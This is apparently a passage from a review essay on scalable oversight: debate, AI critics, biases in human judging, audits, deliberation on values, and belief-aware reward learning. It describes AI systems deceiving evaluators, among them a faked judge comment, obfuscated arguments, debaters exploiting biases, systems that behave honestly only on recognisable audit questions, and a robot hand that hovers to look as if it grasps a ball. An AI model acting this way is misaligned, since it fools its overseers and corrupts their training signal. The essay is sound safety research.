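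None of these training experiments used human judges. A model's weaknesses may differ from a person's, and a person might immediately notice that a comment in the solution was faked to look like the judge's own. People also have weaknesses that models lack, such as getting tired. The problems also had definite answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about tasks where experts disagree on what makes a good answer.

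People would probably not judge most training debates, because training needs far more verdicts than they could provide. Wells and colleagues expect developers to use an AI judge, perhaps after adjusting it to match people's verdicts on a small set of debates. If people judged that set about as accurately as in the human trials, they would get 30 to 40% of the verdicts wrong.

### Letting the advisers agree

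Debaters have to defend their answers even when the other side has a good point. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two models to work out together which answer was right. Each model first answers a hard question independently. If they disagree, they look for the crux, the premise or step that explains their disagreement, and examine the evidence for it. Either model can change its answer. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

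On 620 expert-level questions where the two advisers disagreed and exactly one was right, the judge's average accuracy was:

| Help for the judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate between the advisers | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each adviser | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

One of the two advisers was always right, so debate did no better than picking one at random, which would have given 50%. Collaboration's advantage over debate is largest when the judge is weak. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 to 4 points better.

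However, the judge contributed very little to the collaborative method. The advisers nearly always reached agreement, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% essentially measures how often two models reach the right answer through discussion. Always accepting the stronger adviser's first answer would have scored 64.6% without any discussion, provided someone knew which adviser was stronger.

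Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are honest, and their study had no human participants. Two advisers with the same misconception, or the same reason to mislead, could agree on a wrong answer. In a debate, the evaluator at least knows there is a disagreement to look into. Collaboration might suit people better if the advisers showed them the crux and left them to check it. A trial would have to measure whether people checked it or simply accepted the agreed answer.

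### Research proposals

All these studies measure accuracy against known answers, but the evaluators who most need help are those making judgements with no known answer, such as which research project to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model that could do this well might make a useful critic or judge of research.

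The researchers' own opinions served as the answer key, but they often disagreed. Before any discussion, two researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and then score the proposals again. Keeping only the preferences that researchers now held with strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. Some earlier disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

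Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice in these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Nearly all the models tested were close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing, including some that were among the best at other tasks.

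With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points. The 77% also applies to a selection of clear cases, so researchers would agree less often about an ordinary pair of proposals. Nobody carried out the projects to see which were worth doing, so the researchers' agreement doesn't show that they were right. Discussion made these researchers agree more, but in Carro's trial, where the answers were known, it didn't change people's accuracy.

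Still, the gap between models and researchers is a problem for using AI critics on research proposals. Elasky and colleagues found that critiques helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling good answers from bad, and current models seem to be worse at this than the experts they would help. Models could still point out a misread sentence or a calculation error, which an expert can check without relying on the model's opinion of the project.

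## When help steers the evaluator

In Carro and colleagues' trial, a single persuasive adviser made people more confident but no more accurate. Help corrects a judgement when it leads someone to a fact they can check, but a helper that only has to win their approval may replace one mistake with another.

### Strong judges and weak judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier, which they suspect helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. Some judges drop a bias once someone points it out, so debate can help them. Others like having their bias confirmed, and debaters trained on their verdicts will learn to confirm it because that is the best way to win. Irving and Askell call the idea of this threshold an intuition that could fail. The range of abilities around the threshold where the effect is unclear could be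 very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges often fall below it.

To test the hypothesis, researchers would first measure each judge's unaided accuracy on questions with known answers. They would then train some debaters against strong judges and others against weak ones. If Irving and Askell are right, this training should make the strong judges more accurate and the weak judges less accurate. Without it, an honest debater might win because the liar is unpractised, whatever the judge's ability. In Carro and colleagues' debates, a strong AI judge became more accurate and a small one became much less accurate, which fits the hypothesis. But those debaters had not trained against either judge, or against the people in the human trial.

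### Detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an argument can sway human judges. Two language models argued about who was guilty in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and earned a small bonus for choosing the culprit. Without changing the facts of the case, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in most debates to exploit a known weakness: a liking for long answers, respect for technical vocabulary, attachment to the first account heard, or a tendency to miss faulty logic.

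The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker's suspect was chosen by 66.9% of people when the researchers altered that speaker's side, and by 49.7% when they altered the second speaker's side. The shift is half this difference. Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone because only about 75 people judged each style.

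The true and false sides received these styles about equally often, so overall accuracy barely changed. The published totals imply that people chose correctly about 60% of the time when the altered side accused the culprit and about 43% when it accused the innocent suspect.

The result probably overstates the average effect of such styles, because Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it. But training on judges' verdicts would also select for arguments that sway them, so the debates that were kept may resemble what a trained debater would produce. The cases were also hard. People were right only about half the time even when neither side was altered, and judges who could check a decisive fact might be harder to sway. Finally, Liu and colleagues never altered both sides of a debate at once.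 In training, both debaters would learn whatever styles win, so the effects might partly cancel.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of style, but each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. If there is a threshold, it may well differ between questions, as Irving and Askell feared.

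Spotting the altered side did not make people more accurate. The 30% of judges who identified it chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but both groups were right about half the time. Distrusting a showy argument helps when the argument is false, but it can also lead people to reject a true one. Familiarity with the style did not protect judges either. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, whereas confident people in Carro's trial were right more often than the rest. Giving more weight to confident evaluators could therefore help in one setting and do harm in another.

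### Flaws that neither side can find

Even a judge with no biases can be misled by a long argument. Barnes and Christiano described this problem, which they call obfuscated arguments, in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer in which nearly every step was sound. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, but neither debater could find the faulty step.

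They illustrate the idea with a very large number that has factors other than 1 and itself. A quick test can prove that these factors exist without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that there are none, and splits this into the claims that there are none below a certain size and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which, and that is too hard for both debaters.

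If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has only a 2% chance of finding it. The judge can't reject every such argument, because an honest one may be just as long and may also depend on every step. Experts often know an answer from experience, using concepts that a layperson lacks, and have to construct a much longer argument to justify it. Whether or not the argument is sound, one debater says the steps are probably all correct, the other says there must be a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge examines looks fine.

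In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debaters repeat this with the chosen part until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. The prover gains when it is right about the direction of the error, and gains more when the error is larger.

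Suppose an argument has 100 steps and both debaters know that exactly one is wrong, but neither knows which. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right and the whole argument a 0% chance, and these estimates are consistent. For 99 of the steps, the estimate is off by only one percentage point. The prover can't tell which step is the exception, so on average it gains nothing by challenging the estimates.

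An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, rho. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most rho × ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so rho is 4 however many studies there are. For a proof in which all 100 steps have to be right, rho is 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step can add up to certain failure. The estimator can defeat unstable arguments even when they are true, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

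The theory also assumes that the honest prover can answer every part correctly and that the two debaters have similar abilities, since a stronger prover could hide flaws from the estimator. In the comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's plainer summary of the work, Irving agreed that a systematic human bias could break the scheme, and Barnes wrote that the new rules do not solve her original examples. The first version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under these rules, with rewards matched to the theory, and still reported misaligned incentives.

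### More claims than anyone can check

A chatbot can also make more factual claims than a person has time to verify. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, in which 19 language models tried to change people's opinions on political issues in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then used AI systems to assess 466,769 of the models' claims, and compared the systems' ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

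Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive usually made them less accurate. In one experiment, a reward model selected, from at least 12 replies, the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. With open-source models, this selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

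| Settings | Shift in opinion | Checkable claims per conversation | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.4 points | 5.6 | 16.0% |
| Most persuasive combination | 15.9 points | 22.1 | 29.7% |

These figures come to about 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation on average and 6.6 with the most persuasive settings. But the inaccuracies don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent facts, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of whatever makes a model produce so many claims. Many of the issues were also matters of opinion, so someone who changed their mind had not necessarily made a mistake.

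Chatbots have much less influence in everyday use. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot that covertly promoted a universal basic income to some of them. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The effect was smaller mainly because persuasive conversations seldom arose naturally. Evaluators read arguments as part of their job, so the larger figure is probably a better estimate for them.

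People also rely too much on AI advice even when nobody designed it to persuade them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made fact-checking faster but led people to accept convincing wrong answers. It also cites a study in which "cognitive forcing", such as making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did.

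### Juries, limits on style and training

A jury cancels out its members' errors only if they don't share them. Suppose every debate were like the average one in Liu's study, so that each judge is right 60% of the time when the true side has the persuasive style and 43% of the time when the false side has it. The majority of 101 judges would be right about 98% of the time in the first case and about 8% in the second, so a large jury would make the style almost decisive. Judges with different weaknesses should do better, but a designer would have to find them by testing people on questions with known answers, since self-reported expertise did not predict accuracy in Liu's study.

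Irving and Askell suggest restricting debaters to styles that people judge well, perhaps calm, factual statements. Hackenburg's results cast doubt on that style, because facts and evidence persuaded people most, but the claims were often less accurate. Limiting the number of claims would be more useful, since the judge could then check each one. In Kenton's training experiment, a word limit stopped the critic from winning just by writing more, though the judge there was an AI model.

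Designers could also warn evaluators when an AI is trying to persuade them. In an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. Judges in a debate already know that both sides are arguing to win, so such a warning would probably help more with one-sided advice.

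Training judges to recognise manipulative styles looks unpromising by itself, given how little recognition helped in Liu's study. Teaching them what evidence to look for might help more. People who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. However, much of this advantage came from one story, in which marks on a carpet revealed who had stolen a necklace. In another story, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Liu and colleagues propose checklists like those that researchers have recommended for courtroom judges, but did not test them.

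Some errors have a simpler remedy, which is to let the judge ask questions. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate in which the judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed. They let the judge of a second debate ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged that debate got it right. Two debates are weak evidence, but allowing questions takes little effort.

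### Checks with a known error rate

Zhang and her co-authors propose that an evaluator accept a claim only after it has passed enough checks, however persuasive the argument for it. Suppose an AI system draws up a conference timetable and claims that it has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions must not overlap, then draws one at random and checks it against the original records. The organiser rejects the timetable if any check fails. Each pass is evidence for the claim, because a timetable with a clash has a known minimum chance of failing each check.

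Let d be the chance that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim, and c the chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − cd. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%, the organiser needs n passes, where (1 − cd)^n is at most 0.05. A true claim can also fail if the organiser slips. If the AI system always supplies the right records, the theory guarantees that the organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least c^n. This gives the following results:

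| Chance that a check exposes a false claim (d) | Chance that the person checks correctly (c) | Passes needed (n) | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 99% | 14 | 87% |
| 1 in 5 | 95% | 15 | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 302 | 5% |

The method therefore works well only if people rarely make mistakes and a false claim fails many of the possible checks. If a timetable breaks just one of 100 requirements, the organiser would do better to check all 100 once. A single flaw in a long argument causes the same difficulty, so random checks do not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

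Zhang and colleagues tested their method only with AI models in place of people, so they did not measure c for human evaluators. They also cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable, so a small check is not always easy. For many tasks, d is also unknown. For example, nobody knows how likely a randomly chosen question is to expose a bad research plan.

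### Audits

Developers can measure how often evaluators make mistakes by mixing questions with known answers into the evaluators' ordinary work and having AI systems argue for both true and false answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a standard measure for such tests, based on how much better an AI system scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the evaluator.

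An audit needs about 400 independent judgements to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points, and a developer who wanted separate figures for long answers and technical language would need about that many for each. Irving considers most experiments since 2020 too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would prefer studies with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She would also ask whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, a much higher standard than beating a comparison group by a statistically significant margin.

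The questions that most need human judgement have no known answers, so developers have to assume that evaluators do about as well on them as on the audit questions. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, an outline of how a developer might argue that a system is safe, lists good human input and the absence of obfuscated arguments among its assumptions. An audit can test both assumptions, but only on questions with known answers. If the AI systems could recognise the audit questions, they could also make the results misleading by arguing honestly on those questions and not on the rest.

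## Deliberation on questions of value

Audits need questions with known answers, which questions of value don't have. For example, no reference source can settle whether an assistant should help a family hide a diagnosis from a dying relative. Designers have to define better judgement on such questions before they can help people reach it.

### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls described an influential way to deliberate about values, called reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements about particular cases and some general principles, and when these conflict, revises whichever seems less secure. For example, someone might feel that a family should be free to keep bad medical news from a relative, but also believe that people have a right to know about their own bodies. They then think of a patient who told her doctor she never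 wanted to hear bad news, so they amend the principle: people have a right to know unless they have chosen not to. The amended principle still counts against the family, because nobody has asked the relative whether they want to know. The person reaches equilibrium when their judgements and principles fit together and new cases no longer force a change.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* uses the idea as a possible definition of alignment: an aligned system would act on the judgements people would reach with all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to consider it. This is looser than Rawls's version, since it doesn't mention principles. Nobody could carry out such a process, so practical methods such as debate would aim to approximate it.

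Irving and Askell don't expect even this ideal to settle everything. Some right answers depend on the community. In a trust game, one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return, and returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another. They also expect that people and cultures will still disagree at equilibrium. An aligned system would then recognise the disagreement and either choose an action that is reasonable on both views or wait while people think further. In the family's case, it might suggest asking the relative how much she wants to know. A driver whose brakes fail can't wait before swerving left or right, but Irving and Askell believe that waiting is usually possible for decisions that affect long-term safety.

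### Value as the outcome of a process

Christiano, who considers even the easy goal inference problem unsolved, proposes defining what a person values as the conclusion of a deliberation guided by that person's own responses, instead of looking for a hidden utility function. A designer with a complete table of someone's behaviour could look up what the person would first ask about the family, what they would say on hearing the answer, which argument they would want to hear next, and so on until the deliberation ends.

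The designer now has to define good deliberation rather than say which actions were mistakes. This includes deciding how long the person gets, who supplies the arguments, and whether the person can sleep on it. The person might reach a different conclusion if a skilled salesman chose the arguments than if they chose the arguments themselves. People may find it easier to agree on good conditions for thinking than on a full list of human errors, though this is only a hope.

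The conclusion may also depend on the order of the arguments. Suppose someone accepts any plausible argument unless it conflicts with one they have already accepted. They hear one argument about a patient's right to know and another about a family's duty to protect her. They accept whichever comes first and reject the other. The two orders therefore lead to opposite positions, and more time would not change either. Real people are less rigid. A designer could also repeat the process with the arguments in different orders, and treat the question as undecided if the conclusions differed.

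Two people can begin with different judgements and reach different reflective equilibria without either making a mistake. This need not be a problem for an assistant that serves one person, but it means that deliberation may not produce a single answer for training a model that serves millions.

The economist Robert Sugden raises a more basic objection. Irving and Askell quote him as denying that a person is a perfectly rational being inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If he is right, removing someone's errors would not uncover preferences that were there all along. Irving and Askell take this objection seriously and say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans. Christiano's proposal is less exposed to the objection because it doesn't assume an underlying rational self, but it does need some reason to treat the outcome of one process, rather than another,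 as what the person values.

### Predicting slow judgements from fast ones

Long deliberation is expensive, so a training set made up entirely of careful judgements would be small. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to make up for having few careful judgements by adding many fast ones. If a model could learn when a person's first guess resembles the answer they reach after deliberation, developers would need to pay for fewer careful judgements.

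More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgements on two tasks. In one, they judged which of two quantities was larger, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it during the next minute and again during three more minutes. In the other, they judged whether politicians' statements were true. For this task, they had up to eight minutes in total and could use a search engine.

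The researchers then trained models to predict the slow judgements. The table gives each method's average squared error, so lower is better.

| Prediction method | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, trained with all the slow judgements | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best model, trained with about 3% of the slow judgements | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Predict the true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |

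With only about 3% of the slow judgements, the best models kept roughly two-thirds of their advantage over always predicting 50%. However, Evans and colleagues concluded that their data was unlikely to be a good test, partly because the slow judgements differed too little from the fast ones. The last row of the table, which also gives the people's own Brier scores, supports this conclusion. On political statements, even the slow judgements scored barely better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%, so predicting them perfectly would have been of little use.

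Both tasks had factual answers, though the method doesn't require them. The researchers also asked scientists how useful particular papers were for their own work, but collected too few replies to use. For questions of value, a designer would also have to defend the assumption that the slow answer is better. Extra time lets people check a factual answer, but on the family's question it might only let them find better excuses for their first reaction.

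### Drafting a statement for a group

Deliberation can also involve other people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built to help small groups find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement when they deliberate under ideal conditions.

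Groups of about five people in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. The members then ranked these themselves and wrote critiques of the winner. The system used the critiques to draft revised statements for another vote. Each question took about 15 minutes.

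To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues trained human mediators and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed its statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for their greater length. Groups ranked revised statements higher when the machine had received their critiques than when it had not.

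Participants also changed their positions. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person joining the majority raises this measure by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five groups. Agreement didn't rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, but they never talked to each other, so the experiment doesn't compare the machine with an ordinary conversation. Views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation may matter more than whether a person or the machine does it.

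The machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and its revised statements gave them 36%. Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Another trial provides some evidence against the worry that deliberation shifts each group's opinions according to whichever arguments happen to come up in it. Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people representative of the UK population and had every group discuss the same nine questions. On five of these, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The evidence is limited because the analysis was exploratory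 and three of the five shifts were marginal. All the groups also had the same AI mediator, although the researchers found no significant sign that a slant in its statements explained the shifts.

A group can reach agreement without improving its judgement. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group can unite behind a misinformed statement. People may also endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by a critic named Volpe that Habermas himself saw consensus as a precondition of good discourse and not its goal, so optimising for consensus may work against deliberation.

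Larger groups would make the results harder to check. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a system seeking endorsement from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at every level and see where their view was left out.

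### Which value is wiser

A group statement records what people can agree on now. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that people's values improve as they learn, and that voting or averaging would discard this learning. They propose recording it in a "moral graph".

A chatbot interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a particular situation and sets aside whatever matters only as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second reflects something they value. The chatbot writes the remaining considerations on a "values card", which is more specific than a word like "honesty" or a slogan like "pro-choice". For a question about abortion, one participant's card was about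 encouraging the person to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and another card was about helping her find people with more life experience. An assistant could follow both cards in the same conversation, even though the slogans on the two sides of the debate conflict.

Participants then compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation. A value counts as wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other one, perhaps because it captures what was important about the other or balances it against something else. Each judgement adds an arrow to the graph, and the values that people find wisest rank highest.

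In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even when their own value had not come out as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named these people as experts.

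These results suggest that people can accept a process even when they don't get their way, which matters if the answers are to guide a model that many people use. But they don't establish that the top values are wiser. Participants judge wisdom with the experience they have now, so they might undervalue something that takes more experience to appreciate, although the abortion example is encouraging. The comparisons could also form a loop, with B wiser than A, C wiser than B and A wiser than C, leaving no value at the top.

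### Seeing the assumptions behind an answer

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an aid for people thinking alone. A chatbot asked whether we should fear death may reply that fear isn't useful, answering an easier question without saying so. The aid instead presents the possible answers as a tree of decisions. The user might first decide whether death is total annihilation or a transition to something else. Each choice leads to further decisions and eventually to an answer. The user can go back and choose differently, or start from an answer and trace the assumptions behind it.

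Language models build the tree, check it and repair it. One check looks for reasonable options that are missing, and another looks for options that commit the user to more than their wording suggests. Ye and colleagues adjusted these checks with help from one expert in each of three fields. The adjusted checks then matched the experts' verdicts on 91% of new test cases. The trees for philosophy averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers, and those about how an AI system should respond to a difficult request averaged 173 decisions and 394 answers.

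Fifteen students tried the system, five each in philosophy, AI and poetry. The philosophy students wrote a short essay with help from ChatGPT, then explored the tree and revised the essay. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or conclusion, one reorganised the argument and one added open questions. The AI group, all computer science students, ranked four ready-made answers to a request and described how an assistant should respond. They then spent about 35 minutes with the tree. Two changed their ideal answer, and the other three kept it but added considerations or an offer of help.

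A student in the AI group had to decide whether an assistant should polish an essay that called European colonisation a blessing for indigenous people. The student first said it should refuse, leaned towards helping after considering that the essay might be a class exercise, then went back to refusing after realising that people could use this excuse as a workaround. Comparing only the first and last answers would show no change, though the student now had a reason for rejecting the main exception. Confidence would also be a poor guide. It rose for three of the five students in this group and fell for two, one of whom said greater clarity had made them less confident.

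The tree always came after the other method, so some of the revisions may reflect extra time to think. People can also let the tree replace the thinking it is meant to support. One philosophy student worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", but still found the system very helpful.

### Testing without an answer key

When the right answers are unknown, researchers can still test whether people's judgements have properties that good judgements ought to have. However, a bad process can also pass any one of these tests.

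| Property | How to test it | How a bad process could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | Ask again a month later | People become stubborn |
| Insensitivity to framing and order | Randomly vary the wording and the order of arguments | One argument overwhelms all the others |
| Later endorsement | Ask people again after they have lived with the result or heard the best case against it | The process changes what people approve of |
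| Agreement among people who began apart | Compare their positions before and after | People give in to the majority |

The test of order can measure the size of the problem. Suppose researchers randomly split 200 people into two equal groups, which hear the arguments about the dying relative in different orders. If 70% of one group and 50% of the other conclude that the assistant should refuse to help the family, order changes the answer for at least 20% of people. The true share could be higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers could then repeat the test with people who had help with their deliberation and see whether the gap was smaller.

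Running the tests together makes them harder to pass by accident. Researchers could also give people helpers who lean in opposite directions. If people reached the same conclusion with either helper and still held it a month later, the helper's persuasion would be less likely to explain it.

Of the four properties, agreement has the best evidence. Tessler and colleagues measured it within groups and looked for common shifts across them. Klingefjord and colleagues' main figures cover people's endorsement of the process and its result, not of a decision they had lived with. The evidence on stability covers very short periods. Evans and colleagues tracked judgements over minutes, Tessler and colleagues surveyed people immediately before and after deliberation, and Ye and colleagues recorded revisions within a single session. None of these three experiments compared different framings or orders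 of argument, so some of the aids might move people to new positions that they would abandon a week later or if the wording were different.

### Preferences formed in the asking

A test of stability makes most sense if people already have a preference that a good question can bring out, but psychologists have found that people often construct their preferences while answering. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear the equivalent number who die. Their preferences also vary with the wording and order of survey questions, and with whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Making a choice can itself change what people want, since they often value the chosen option more afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in their criticism of preference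 matching, likewise treat preferences as something people construct from their values and reasons.

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour may therefore have no fixed reward function to find. More data would then average over preferences that were changing, partly because of the system that collected the data. Kanwal and Tran describe earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, who found that different methods favour preferences from different moments. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences people had when they gave their demonstrations. RLHF favours what they think after the interaction, and a social media feed favours what holds their attention during it. If a system changes people's preferences during the interaction, these methods can give different results even without measurement error.

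For researchers who help evaluators, this means that no way of asking is neutral. A critique, a debate or a tree of decisions partly forms the judgement it is supposed to improve. An unaided question also shapes the answer, as the medical example shows, so this influence is not a reason to stop helping. Help can at least give people the relevant facts and enough time when they form a preference on the spot. But designers have to say which kinds of influence are acceptable, because they can no longer defend their help just by saying that it reveals what people wanted all along.

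Kanwal and Tran propose setting limits on that influence. One is reflective endorsement: at the end of a period, people should not look back and wish that things had gone differently. A system could satisfy this by changing people until they approved of whatever it had done. They therefore add a limit on how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have been, both at any one time and in total:

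Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Here Δ(t) is the gap between the person's expected preferences with the system and without it, B is the limit on the sum of the gaps over time, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any time. If a video app widened the gap by 0.02 each week, the gap would be 0.20 after ten weeks and the weekly gaps would add up to 1.10. That sum would exceed a limit of B = 1, though no single week's change looked large.

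This proposal includes no experiments. Its hardest part is comparing what a person wants with what they would have wanted without the system, which nobody can observe. For a student, the right comparison may be with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what the student cares about. For someone with an addiction, leaving their preferences unchanged may be worse than changing them. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such cases need further judgements about which changes are improvements. Those judgements again raise the question of what counts as a mistake, this time about changes in preferences.

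Choosing changes people's preferences mostly on questions where those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Hardly anyone's wish to stay alive depends on how a survey is worded. But an evaluator who has never thought about whether an assistant should help a family keep a secret may form an opinion in the few minutes it takes to compare two answers.

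## Combining help for evaluators with inference from their answers

An evaluator's answer depends on both what they want and what they think the AI system did. Designers can give evaluators a better view of what the system did, and they can allow for evaluators' remaining mistakes when interpreting the answers. Most of the methods described so far do only one of these, but a few do both.

### What the evaluator thought the robot did

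The simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball earned good ratings because evaluators thought it had grasped the ball. Those ratings were accurate about grasping. The training process went wrong by treating them as ratings of hovering. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse how to avoid this with a belief model, which describes what an evaluator thinks the AI system did. An evaluator who isn't sure gives each possible behaviour a probability and judges the average:

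perceived reward = Σ B(b) × R(b)

Here B(b) is the probability the evaluator assigns to behaviour b, and R(b) is what b is worth to them. When the evaluator compares two clips, these perceived rewards replace the true ones in the Boltzmann choice model.

Suppose an evaluator values a grasp at 1 and a hand that is only in front of the ball at 0. A front camera films the hand hovering in front of the ball, and the evaluator rates the clip 1 because they believe the hand has grasped it. A naive learner assumes that evaluators see everything, so it infers that being in front of the ball is worth 1. A belief-aware learner interprets the rating using what the evaluator believed, so it infers that grasping is worth 1. It learns nothing about the value of being in front of the ball, because the evaluator has not knowingly rated that. If a side camera then shows the gap between the hand and the ball,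 the evaluator rates the clip 0, and the belief-aware learner can infer both values.

The side view doesn't have to be clear. Suppose the evaluator is 70% sure of a grasp from the front view, and so rates the clip 0.7. A grasp worth 1 and a hover worth 0 would explain this rating, but so would a value of 0.7 for both. If the evaluator is only 20% sure from a blurry side view and rates that clip 0.2, only the correct values of 1 for a grasp and 0 for a hover fit both ratings.

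Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Unlimited comparisons determine how much better one course of behaviour is than another if every change to those differences would alter at least one of the evaluator's choice probabilities. Otherwise, no amount of data from the same views of the behaviour can determine all of the differences.

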